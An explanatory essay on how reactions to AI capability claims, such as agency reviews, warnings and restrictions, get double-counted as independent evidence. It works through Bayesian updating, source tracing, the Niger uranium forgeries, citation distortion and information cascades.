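# When policy responses are read as proof of AI capability

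## How an action comes to be cited as evidence

In an evidence loop, a claim leads to an action, which people then cite as further evidence for the claim. In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, an encryption standard widely used in online finance. On 30 November the German Federal Office for Information Security announced that its cryptographers were reviewing the rumour and would give no assessment until they had finished, according to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026). The same day, Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026) described the review correctly in its text, but its headline ended "German Cybersecurity Agency Warns RSA May Have Been Cracked". To anyone who read only the headline, a government warning seemed to be further evidence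 for the rumour, but the agency had announced only that it was reviewing it.

A policy response is anything a government or AI company does because of a belief about AI, such as a warning, a restriction, a safeguard, a meeting or a law. Observers read policy responses as signs of what AI can do, and they are often right to. Officials may have seen test results that outsiders haven't, and a company that holds back a finished model gives up revenue, so it presumably has a reason. But officials may also have acted on the same newspaper story everyone else read, in which case their action adds no evidence that the story is true. Outsiders may not be able to tell which of these happened.

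### The steps of a loop

A loop starts when someone makes a claim. The claim usually has a root source, the first observation, test or disclosure that all later accounts rely on, but sometimes nobody can find it. According to EconoTimes' *Germany’s BSI Assesses Musk Claim That RSA-2048 May Be Breakable* (2026), the German review began after Elon Musk repeated the rumour. Musk had written only that he had "heard this from a few people".

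Someone then acts in response to the claim. They need not believe it, because a careful office checks a claim when it doesn't know whether it is true. Information is first lost at this step, because the action is public but most of the reasons for it are not. More can be lost when a journalist or another official reports the action, since headlines favour stronger verbs than "reviewing". Finally, a reader who has already heard the claim takes the report as new support and becomes more confident a second time.

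Only that last step has to contain a mistake. The reader can end up overconfident even if the people who passed on the rumour were honest, the agency was sensible and the journalist was accurate. This makes loops harder to catch than ordinary misinformation, in which someone has usually got a fact wrong. Checking each statement for accuracy will not find the error, because it lies in how the reader adds the statements up.

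The loop can also repeat. When public confidence rises, other governments and companies come under pressure to respond, and they can point to the first agency as their reason. Each time, more institutions take the claim seriously, even though no one has run a new test.

### What makes evidence independent

Statisticians use the likelihood ratio to measure how much an observation should change someone's belief in a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation is equally likely either way and should change nobody's mind. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio, so someone who starts at even odds and sees evidence with a ratio of 4 should move to 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

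Suppose the police accuse a driver of running a red light. A woman on the pavement says the light was red. She would say "red" 80 percent of the time if it was red and 20 percent of the time if it was green, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. A man across the road, who is equally reliable and has never spoken to her, also says it was red. If the odds were even to begin with, the two statements together raise them to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94 percent that the light was red.

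If the man instead had his back to the road and the woman told him afterwards that the light was red, he would say "red" whatever colour it was. Given her story, his statement is equally certain whether the light was red or green. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability that the light was red stays at 80 percent even with a second witness.

In symbols, let C be the claim, R the report that an observer has already counted and A the later action. Then

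odds of C after R and A = prior odds of C × P(R | C) / P(R | not C) × P(A | R, C) / P(A | R, not C)

The final fraction measures what the action adds to the evidence. When the action depends on the truth only through the report, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the action adds nothing. The action is then conditionally independent of the truth, given the report. People caught in a loop use P(A | C) / P(A | not C) instead, which leaves out R. For the man with his back to the road, this second fraction is 4, which is correct, and someone who had met only him, not the woman, would be right to go to 80 percent on his word. His testimony is redundant only for people who have heard hers.

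The term "conditionally independent" also applies to the two good witnesses, but in a different sense, which causes some confusion. Their statements are correlated because both witnesses were looking at the same light. They count as separate evidence because, once the colour of the light is fixed, a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. In the hearsay case, it is the first statement that is held fixed, and the second statement then has no remaining link to the truth. In the sense that matters for loops, evidence is independent if its errors do not come from the same root source as evidence already counted.

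A reader who counts a rumour as new evidence each time someone repeats or reacts to it can quickly become too confident that it is true. In an invented example, she starts by giving the rumour a 1 percent chance, and hearing it warrants a likelihood ratio of 4. Counting it once brings her to about 4 percent. If she counts it again when a celebrity repeats it, when an agency opens a review and when a headline announces the review, she reaches about 72 percent.

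Real actions rarely have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. If an agency would have publicly dismissed a rumour it knew to be false, then its decision to open a review instead is slight evidence for the rumour. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the agency could have known if the rumour was false. An office with no access to a company's unreleased models can hardly dismiss a rumour about them, so it would probably open a review in either case, and the ratio stays close to 1.

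Errors can also spread without contact between people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, note that many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, don't measure the ability they are meant to. Two laboratories that use the same faulty benchmark will make the same mistake even if they have never been in contact. Counting documents is also an unreliable way to count root sources. A dozen articles about the German review could all rest on one rumour. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If "separately" is right, that one page rests on two root sources.

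### Circular inference, causal feedback and informed actors

The mistake described so far, circular inference, changes only what people believe. A reader counts a claim as evidence, then counts an action that followed from the claim as if it were new evidence.

A similar inference can be sound when the actor has private information, meaning information the public lacks. On 2 December 2026, two days after the German announcement, US cybersecurity officials warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The officials would have been much less likely to issue that warning if no company had told them of a discovery, so a reader who knew only the rumours had good reason to treat it as evidence of one. But that reader should conclude no more than the warning stated. The officials also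 said that there was no immediate and widespread threat, and anyone who took their words as proof that RSA-2048 had been broken would be back to circular inference, relying on the old rumour for what the warning did not say.

An agency can also know more than the public without being an independent source. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery valid after the US National Security Agency (NSA) had briefed it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). British officials may well have examined the matter carefully, and their judgement is some evidence that the discovery holds up. But it concerns the same discoveries as the American warning, so it doesn't add as much evidence as a third laboratory finding the flaws would.

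Causal feedback differs in that the response changes the capability or the harm itself. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their joint statement that they would move their own systems to encryption without the weaknesses by the middle of 2027. If most others do the same, the weaknesses may never hurt anyone, and a later observer could mistake that success for proof that the danger was imaginary.

A single action can have all three effects. The American warning gave the public new information, pushed organisations to change their systems and gave headline writers a fresh item to count twice. Circularity is therefore a property of a reader's inference, not of the action, and depends on what that reader has already counted. The same announcement can be news to one person and repetition to another. A reader can usually tell whether an inference is circular by asking what the actor knew that the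 reader had not already taken into account, and whether the actor would have done the same thing if the claim were false.

### Older relatives of the problem

In circular reporting, also called false confirmation, information appears to come from several independent sources but comes from only one. For example, intelligence agencies in several countries cited the same forged papers about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. In an information cascade, people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose but not why. At some point they follow the crowd whatever their own information suggests, so later choices add no new information. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that makes itself true, as when depositors who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

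An evidence loop is most like circular reporting, except that one of the links is an action. An editor who compares two articles may notice copied wording, but an agency's review or a company's restriction looks nothing like the rumour that prompted it. Such actions also take money and staff time, which people reasonably see as a sign of conviction. That conviction may be real and still rest only on the original report.

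### Why AI is prone to evidence loops

Outsiders often cannot test claims about the most capable AI systems, as they could with some effort in most other fields. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have internal systems stronger than anything they offer the public, and building a comparable one to check a result costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, which, if it continued, would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. A university group cannot repeat that kind of experiment, so it can only ask for access or wait for the release.

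Developers know what safety problems came up during training and how a model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this confidential, partly for defensible reasons such as security and trade secrets. The public sees the decisions that followed. People reasonably infer the evidence from those decisions, but they cannot tell when two decisions came from the same test. Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations of the models. Someone who cites both a worrying evaluation and the restricted release it led to as separate evidence has counted the evaluation twice.

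Officials must also act early. Bengio and colleagues call their position an "evidence dilemma" because officials who move too soon may bring in useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Capabilities change from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. Many responses are therefore precautions that people take because they could not rule a danger out, before anyone has shown that it exists. That is often the right policy. But "we could not rule it out" describes the limits of testing, and it easily becomes "they found it" after a press release and a news story.

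But secrecy also makes it more likely that an informed actor's behaviour carries real information, so an observer who ignored official action altogether would lose some of the best evidence available. In the cryptography case, the companies and the US administration issued coordinated statements on 5 December, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026), and the people behind those statements plainly knew far more than their readers. Yet the two companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, so agreement between the company and government accounts is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had been prepared independently. The companies also declined to publish their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries, and an outsider would need roughly those details to check that the two findings were separate.

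## Tracing evidence back to its origin

To tell whether two pieces of evidence are separate, a reader has to find out what each author saw and what each took from someone else. This takes six steps.

1. State the claim narrowly: which model, which ability, under what conditions and at what date. "AI can hack companies" is too loose to trace, because almost any news about hacking will seem to support it.
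2. List every item that anyone offers in support, including actions as well as documents.
3. For each item, write down what its author observed first-hand, and when. "Nothing" is a common answer and a useful one.
4. Draw an arrow from each source to whoever used it.
5. Merge the items whose arrows lead back to the same root source.
6. Mark any root that is out of sight, such as a classified report or a confidential test.

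In an invented example, people say that a new model, Heron, can break into company networks. The narrower claim is that in March Heron took control of a simulated office network, with no human help and nobody defending it. Supporters offer five items of evidence: the developer's report on the March test, the developer's decision to sell only to selected customers, a government agency's warning to businesses, a newspaper article about the warning, and a test that a university group ran in May on its own network. The developer's staff watched the March test, and the company restricted sales because of it. The agency's officials had read the report but ran no tests, and the journalist had read the warning. Four of the five items therefore trace back to the March test, and the May test is the only other original source. If the university group had borrowed the developer's simulated network, the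 two tests would share any fault in it, and the diagram should show that too.

A merged item stays in the analysis, but how much it counts has to be calculated. If the agency had also tried Heron on a government network, its warning would have two origins, including the agency's own test, and the reader should split the entry. The narrow wording also helps keep irrelevant items off the list. For example, a minister's remark that AI increasingly helps attackers may be true, but it isn't evidence about what Heron did in March.

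### Signs of a shared root

Authors often don't say what they relied on, so the reader has to infer some of the links between sources. Timing is the easiest clue. Officials who act within hours or days of a public claim have rarely had time to test it, so they are probably responding to the claim itself. Timing can mislead when a company has briefed an agency weeks before the claim became public, so the relevant date is when the officials first learned of the matter.

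Repeated figures and phrases are another clue that sources share an origin, since people working independently seldom arrive at the same round number or odd wording. Shared mistakes are even better evidence. Editors of ancient texts have long used them to work out which manuscripts were copied from which, because two scribes are far less likely to make the same error independently than to agree on the correct word. Similarly, two articles that give the same wrong release date for a model probably have a common source.

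If a citation leads only to another citation, the reader hasn't reached the original source yet. Comparing the verbs at each step also helps. If an agency is "examining" a claim in one account and "warning" of a danger in the next, as happened with the German review of the RSA-2048 rumour, the reader should look for a new observation made between the two. If there isn't one, the stronger wording came from the retelling.

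### How citation alone can build authority

The fullest demonstration of this comes from medicine. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, the protein known for injuring the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the muscle too. He searched 766 papers and found 242 that addressed the claim. For each, he recorded what it stated, which earlier papers it cited in support and whether it had its own data, and he used these records to map 675 citations.

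The claim rested on very little data. Four influential papers reported evidence for it, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably described mostly the same data. Six other papers reported data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of the six came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients in total. They reported no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the rest, out of the thousands of fibres in a typical biopsy. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers. Dislike of a rival laboratory can't explain this, because two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones.

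Greenberg also counted citation paths, which are chains of papers in which each cites the next. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. Four review articles from a single research group, none containing new data, lay on 95 percent of all paths. The path counts overstate the growth in some ways, since reviews that cite other reviews multiply paths quickly. But a newcomer who follows the references encounters the literature through these paths.

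Authors also stated claims with more certainty as they passed them on. One early paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it as stating that the deposits do come before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting this claim about timing, but nine of them led to papers that made no statement about timing. In another case, three papers cited a study as confirming the main claim, although it had found no amyloid in three of its five patients. Over ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

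Greenberg also obtained nine grant proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found biased or invented support for claims in eight. A public funder may pay for research partly because the literature looks settled, and the researchers then publish papers that make it look more settled.

To test his explanation, Greenberg simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical findings then available. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities by the same network measure that had identified the supportive ones. That is fairly good evidence that selective citation produced the imbalance. It doesn't show whether the claim is true, since Greenberg ran no experiments on muscle. His results also depend on how he read each sentence, although a colleague checked 17 percent of the papers, including all those with direct data. The pattern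 also appears outside research on this disease. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* reports that scientists were 1.5 times more likely to cite a study that found harm from this plastics chemical than one that found none.

### The uranium that Iraq was supposed to be buying

Intelligence services can miss this kind of error even though they employ people to catch it. Between October 2001 and March 2002, the CIA circulated three reports about an agreement by Niger to supply uranium to Iraq. All three came from one foreign intelligence service, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. A week after the second report, the US Defense Intelligence Agency based its own report on it, putting the amount at 500 tons. CIA analysts knew that the evidence had a single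 source. When Vice President Dick Cheney asked about the deal, they told him that the information came "exclusively" from a foreign service and lacked crucial details.

US officials then repeated the figure without that caveat. According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee's July 2004 report, the 500 tons appeared in a CIA handbook for policymakers, which added that this was enough for 50 nuclear devices, and in a draft speech for President George W. Bush. The CIA had the line removed from the speech in October 2002. Its officials told the White House that the evidence was weak and that they had already told Congress the British, who had published a similar claim in September, were exaggerating. Yet in December CIA analysts criticised Iraq for leaving the Niger purchase out of its weapons declaration to the United Nations, and noted that the British dossier had raised the same point.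 In January 2003 Bush told the nation that "the British government has learned" of Iraqi efforts to buy African uranium.

France's apparently separate confirmation relied on the same papers. In November 2002, a French official told American diplomats that his government had information about an attempted purchase and believed it to be true. The United States did not learn where that information came from until March 2003, according to the Arms Control Association.

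Those papers were forgeries. An Italian journalist had brought copies to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002, and a State Department analyst became suspicious almost immediately. One of the accompanying documents described a military campaign against the major powers by a group that included both Iraq and Iran, and it bore the same stamp as the uranium papers. CIA analysts didn't ask for copies at the time because, they told the Senate committee, they believed they already had the verbatim text from the foreign service and the papers would add nothing new. The papers surfaced a year after the first CIA report, so a reader who went by dates alone would have mistaken them for new support for it. The CIA later concluded that its original reports had been based on the forgeries.

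Checks that should have settled the matter did little. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger in February 2002, and he came back doubting that any uranium sale had happened. The committee's *Niger Conclusions* record that his trip changed no analyst's mind. Most thought it made the original reports more credible, while the State Department's analysts thought it supported their doubts. Asking for corroboration made things worse. In January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for evidence of a nuclear programme other than Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes. One analyst told the committee that he would not have put the uranium in his best case, but that he "ratcheted" down the threshold for including it when asked what else there was.

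Applied to this case, the tracing procedure gives the following list.

| Item | What its authors had to go on | Root |
|---|---|---|
| Three CIA reports, October 2001 to March 2002 | Accounts from one foreign service | Forged papers |
| Defense Intelligence Agency report, February 2002 | The second CIA report | Forged papers |
| French statement, November 2002 | The papers themselves | Forged papers |
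| US Navy report, November 2002 | A tip about uranium in a warehouse in Benin | Separate, but US officials who looked saw what seemed to be bales of cotton |
| Iraqi visit to Niger, 1999 | A real visit whose purpose is in dispute | Separate |
| British dossier, September 2002 | Intelligence that London has not disclosed | Unknown |

British officials have maintained that they had reliable intelligence of their own, and they had not seen the forged papers when they published the dossier. The Arms Control Association doubts that this undisclosed intelligence would prove the claim, and outsiders cannot say with any confidence whether it came from the forgeries or from a separate source.

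### Sourcing rules for intelligence analysts

Many military and police services grade each report twice. A letter from A to F rates the reliability of the source, and a number from 1 to 6 rates the credibility of the information. The two need separate grades because a trustworthy official can repeat a false story in good faith and a known liar can tell the truth. The top grade for information means that other, independent sources have confirmed it, so an analyst who mistakes a copy of the same report for confirmation will wrongly give it that grade.

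The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive on written analysis, ICD 206 (*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), tells analysts to cite the "most original source" that presents the information in usable form. An analyst who takes a figure from another agency's summary should go back to the report behind it. Analysts should also briefly describe anything that affects a source's quality, such as its access to the facts, its motives and the chance that someone is using it to deceive. If the source is a phone call or a web page that may disappear, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year.

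The rule most relevant to evidence loops concerns the summary statement, a paragraph that assesses all of a report's sources together. Analysts should use it to explain which sources matter most to the main judgements and which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". To do this properly, they have to treat sources that share an origin as one. An analyst doing this for the Niger reports in late 2002 would have had to ask where the French information came from. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but doesn't require them.

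These rules also do little to help the public. ODNI has agencies remove the sourcing from any analysis before they publish it, understandably, to protect secrets. The public version of an intelligence assessment therefore lacks the information that would show whether it adds anything to earlier reports.

### Reports of what institutions privately believe

Some of the most persuasive evidence about AI comes as a remark in conversation, such as "people at the ministry are privately very worried". The speaker may well know people at the ministry, but has observed only a few conversations. Listeners are tempted to move their opinion towards that of the officials, who may have seen more.

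Remarks of this kind tend to lean towards the speaker's own view, which can happen without anyone lying. People mostly know officials who resemble them, perhaps because they share a profession or a home city, or because they have already won those officials over. The officials have reason to sound agreeable to someone who could help or obstruct them. An advocate who can report that the government is coming round to their view will find it easier to raise money and hire staff, and anyone who predicted the change will look far-sighted. If people respect the institution, its supposed agreement also lends weight to the speaker's opinion.

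Some biases run in the other direction. A campaigner may exaggerate one institution's indifference to rally a rival institution, or because she had predicted it. These pressures are probably weaker, especially where the institution is powerful and people want its favour. So if someone who thinks AI is dangerous reports that the ministry is unmoved, her report is probably better evidence of the ministry's views than if she had reported that it shared her fears.

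The entry in the list should therefore describe the conversations, for instance "two talks with mid-level officials in spring, reported by someone who holds the same view". Writing "the ministry believes it" would claim more than anyone observed, and the officials who make the decisions may disagree with the ones the speaker met. Even an accurate report of the ministry's opinion needs another arrow to show where the opinion came from. The officials may have read the same published test as everyone else. They may even have got the idea from the speaker, in which case their agreement isn't independent evidence. Such reports are still worth collecting, because people with good contacts sometimes learn things that aren't in any public document.

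### When the trail runs out

Tracing takes time, and decisions often come first. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked the United States for its information on Niger straight after the State Department repeated the uranium charge in a fact sheet on 19 December 2002. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials supplied it on 4 February. The inspectors had concluded by 3 March that the papers were forgeries, which took them less time than getting access had. The invasion of Iraq began on 19 March. A reader with one afternoon can't do what Greenberg did with 766 papers, and should start with the items whose removal would change the conclusion.

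Some trails also end before they reach an observation. Researchers who tried to trace claims about how often physicians die by suicide found no single primary source, as reviewers noted in *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of "Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications"*. Every trail ended in a claim with no citation, a paper that didn't contain the claim, or a paper that the researchers couldn't open. With AI, the trail more often ends at evidence that exists but that only some people have seen, such as a classified briefing, a confidential test or a security flaw that a company won't describe until others have repaired it.

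An item of this kind deserves some weight because the hidden evidence may be good, but it shouldn't count as full confirmation, because that evidence may be the same report the reader has already counted. The letter-and-number system has separate grades, F and 6, for cases that nobody can judge, distinct from "unreliable" and "false". An entry for an unknown root should likewise record that it is unknown, who holds the evidence, which known root it might turn out to share, and what would settle the question. The entry for the British dossier might read "undisclosed intelligence, held in London; officials maintain that it is separate from the forged papers; need the date and origin of each report."

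The reader can then work out the conclusion twice, once as if the item were a copy and once as if it were separate. For the two witnesses to the red light, the results are 80 percent if the second is a copy and 94 percent if he is separate. If he won't say whether he was looking, the answer lies between those figures, depending on how likely it is that he was. Several items with undisclosed origins call for more caution, since they may share the same one. Three agencies that each cite confidential information may all have attended the same briefing, so the cautious calculation should treat them as a single source until someone shows otherwise. If the cautious and generous calculations lead to the same decision, the reader can stop tracing. Otherwise, the reader should give both figures and name whoever could narrow the gap.

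## Calculating how much an action adds

A reader can use tracing to find which items share a root source, but not to decide how far to change her mind when she learns that a regulator has acted. That depends on two things she can roughly quantify: how worried the regulator had to be before acting, and whether its staff knew anything she didn't.

### The action threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L if a danger turns out to be real. If the probability of the danger is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. The precaution is worth its price when p × L is greater than C, which means when

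p > C / L

The ratio C / L is the action threshold. If acting costs €2 million and the potential loss is €100 million, the threshold is 2 percent. An official who is 97 percent sure that the danger doesn't exist should still act, because a 3 percent risk of losing €100 million is an expected loss of €3 million, which is more than the cost of acting. Someone who knows only that she acted can conclude that her estimate of the risk was above 2 percent, but not whether it was 3 percent or 90 percent.

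Real thresholds are harder to estimate. If the precaution would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 4 percent. Actors also weigh the consequences for themselves. An official whom the press would blame for a missed attack, but not for a needless warning, will act at a lower probability than the public interest requires. A company that would lose a year's sales will wait for a higher probability. It may also hold a product back for reasons unrelated to danger, in which case its decision is weak evidence about p.

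When the threshold for acting is low, a decision not to act is stronger evidence than a decision to act. Imagine a regulator that would act in 99 of 100 cases where a danger is real and in 90 of 100 where it isn't. Its action has a likelihood ratio of 99/90, or 1.1, which is barely evidence that the danger is real. Its failure to act has a ratio of 1/10, which is fairly strong evidence that the danger isn't real, but a regulator's decision not to act seldom makes the news.

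### Five regulators and one report

In a longer calculation, the claim is that Heron, the invented model from the tracing example, can break into company networks that people are actively defending. A reader starts by giving this claim a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. The developer then publishes a report of a successful test. The reader judges such a report four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so her odds rise to 4 to 9, or about 31 percent.

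Over the next month, five regulators restrict the use of Heron. All of them have read the report, and none has run a test or has any other private information. From past cases, the reader thinks a regulator acts 60 percent of the time when a danger is real and 20 percent of the time when it isn't, a ratio of 3. But she has already counted the report, so multiplying her odds that the danger is real by 3 for each regulator would make them far too high.

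| After | Counting every regulator as independent | Counting the report once |
|---|---|---|
| The report | 31% | 31% |
| First regulator | 57% | 31% |
| Second regulator | 80% | 31% |
| Third regulator | 92% | 31% |
| Fourth regulator | 97% | 31% |
| Fifth regulator | 99% | 31% |

The right-hand column is correct, because the regulators had no evidence except the report. The report may not even have convinced them. If they gave the claim a 1 percent probability before reading it, they give it about 4 percent afterward. If their threshold for acting is 2 percent, all five act, and their actions make the reader in the middle column almost certain of a claim that each regulator thinks is about 96 percent likely to be false.

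Suppose a national testing agency then tries Heron on its own network and restricts it too. The agency would act with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, regardless of what the developer's report said. That gives a ratio of 4, which raises the odds from 4:9 to 16:9, or 64 percent. A reader who had counted all five regulators would move only from 99.1 to 99.8 percent, even though the agency's action was the only one that gave her new information.

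The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 assume that the agency would have held back if Heron had failed its test, which depends on the agency's threshold for acting. Suppose its staff shared the reader's estimate of 31 percent before testing. A successful break-in raises their estimate to 64 percent, and a failed one lowers it to 10 percent. If their threshold is between 10 and 64 percent, the reader can infer the result from their action. If it is 2 percent, they will restrict Heron either way. The restriction then adds nothing, even though the agency has excellent private information, because neither test result would have changed its decision. The reader would need the test result itself.

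### What a skilled reader of the report adds

The calculation so far assumes that regulators act on any report that sounds alarming. But some regulators employ engineers who can tell good work from bad, so a decision by those regulators to act is some evidence of the report's quality.

Suppose half of all developers test carefully and half carelessly. Both kinds report success 80 percent of the time when a claim is true. When it is false, careful developers still report success 5 percent of the time and careless ones 35 percent. The reader can't tell which kind wrote the Heron report, so she uses the average false-alarm rate of 20 percent, and the ratio is 4, as before. A regulator's engineers can partly tell which kind wrote it, and they recommend restrictions after 90 percent of careful reports and 60 percent of careless ones. Since most false alarms come from careless developers, the regulator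 is more likely to act on a report if the claim is true (75 percent) than if it is false (about 64 percent). The ratio for the regulator's action is therefore about 1.18, which raises the reader's probability that the claim is true from 31 to 34 percent.

Five such teams, each judging the report independently, would raise her estimate to about 51 percent. No number of teams could raise it above 64 percent, because none of them has seen Heron attack anything and the most they can establish is that the report was careful.

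### Sources that share some of their errors

Many sources are partly dependent. For example, two laboratories might test Heron on different networks but use the same attack software. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) treats sources as estimates of an unknown quantity and gives their errors a joint distribution, usually a normal (bell-shaped) one. It shows that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones.

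That number is easy to find in the simplest case, where n sources are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The average of n such estimates has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times that of a single estimate. With k independent sources, it would be 1/k times. Setting the two equal gives

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. As n grows, k approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of sources is worth more than 2 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler described such upper bounds as "remarkably low". In *Question the Consensus of Experts*, Gaba mentions research that found an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts, which would put the limit at about 1.7 independent managers.

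Some of the clearest measurements now come from AI models, because researchers can ask them all the same thousand questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, compared with more than 99.9 percent for independent judges of the same accuracy. The 2.2 figure assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated, which was far from true, but a second method that doesn't need that assumption gave almost the same answer.

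If the errors are normally distributed, the same k can be used to update the odds. If each source alone has a ratio of 3, together they have a ratio of 3 to the power k. Suppose the five regulators had each tested Heron, with errors correlated at 0.5 but unrelated to the developer's. Then k is 5/3, the joint ratio is about 6.2, and the reader's probability rises from 31 to about 73 percent. This method is only approximate for yes-or-no actions.

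The formula also has limits that matter for tracing. At a correlation of 1 it gives k = 1, so five copies of a report are worth one report and add nothing for a reader who has already counted it. An average correlation can also hide how the sources are related. If five of ten sources copy one another and the other five are separate, the average correlation is 0.22 and the formula gives about 3.3, because it describes a plain average in which the copied source gets five votes. A reader who traces the sources and merges the copies has six. So it makes sense to trace first and use the formula for whatever overlap is left. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, but that this number doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. In their tests, errors concentrated in a small group of judges could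 lower the average correlation and still make majority decisions worse.

### How rational actors come to ignore what they know

Later regulators can see what earlier ones did, so their actions can be uninformative even when each has run its own test. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one, and each person also has a private tip, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's tip from that choice. It cancels her own tip for B, so she falls back on the 51 percent and also goes to A. She would have gone there with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 end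 up at A, even though their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often this happens. In their model, actors adopt something when its expected gain exceeds its cost, which is the threshold rule again. For regulators, suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each agency has a confidential test that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. An agency acts if it thinks the claim is more than 50 percent likely to be true, and tosses a coin at exactly 50 percent. The agencies decide in turn, seeing earlier decisions but not earlier test results.

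1. The first agency follows its own test, so everyone can infer the result from what it does.
2. Suppose it acted. The second agency also acts if its test is positive. If its test is negative, the two results cancel and it tosses a coin.
3. Suppose the second agency acted too. That sequence has a probability of 72 percent if the claim is true and 12 percent if it is false, so the third agency starts from odds of 6 to 1. A negative test of its own would cut them to 1.5 to 1, which is still above the threshold. It acts whatever its test shows.
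4. The fourth agency knows this, so it learns nothing from the third. It faces the same odds of 6 to 1 and also acts whatever its test shows, as does every agency after it.

If the first two agencies had both declined to act, every later agency would have declined too. If the first two had split, the third would have been in the same position as the first.

Each agency makes the best decision it can with what it knows, but the confidential results from the third agency onwards never reach the public. An observer who sees ten agencies act should therefore put the odds that they are right at 6 to 1, or 86 percent. If she treats each action as a separate test with a likelihood ratio of 4, she gets odds of more than a million to one. The cascade settles on the wrong answer about 14 percent of the time. If eleven agencies had published their results and gone with the majority, they would have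 been wrong about 1 percent of the time.

Cascades start quickly. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even when private signals are barely better than a coin toss, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1 percent. Cascades also break easily, because they rest on little information. One published negative test would cut the public odds from 6 to 1.5, and the next agency with a negative test of its own would then decline to act. So even after many agencies have agreed, modest news can change what later ones do. Banerjee points out that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

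With a threshold of 2 percent instead of 50, the first agency would act after either test result, so even its action would reveal nothing about the result. Real officials and subjects in laboratory experiments are less consistent than the officials in the model. Some will follow their own evidence when the model's officials would ignore it, which makes their actions more informative to everyone else.

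### One AI forecast behind many decisions

Actors who never observe one another can still act alike if they consult the same AI system. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared AI prediction to the cascade model and applies it to social media users judging whether a news story is true. If the AI is at least as accurate as a single user's own impression, the first user follows it whatever she thinks, and so does everyone after her. With an AI that is 85 percent accurate and users who are 70 percent accurate, an observer who understands that the users are following the AI remains 85 percent confident however many of them agree. An observer who treats each user's judgment as independent evidence is more than 99.9 percent confident by the tenth user, and her confidence keeps rising toward 100 percent as more users agree.

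People don't follow AI this strictly. In data from an earlier experiment, Lu and colleagues found that the average participant gave the AI's prediction about half as much weight as their own impression, but as much as three to six judgements by other participants. A minority trusted the AI more than themselves.

Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, studied a population in which some actors use a shared AI and the rest have their own evidence. If the AI is accurate enough, the whole group ends up wrong exactly as often as the AI, regardless of the other actors' evidence. If the AI is only moderately accurate, improving it somewhat can make a wrong cascade more likely.

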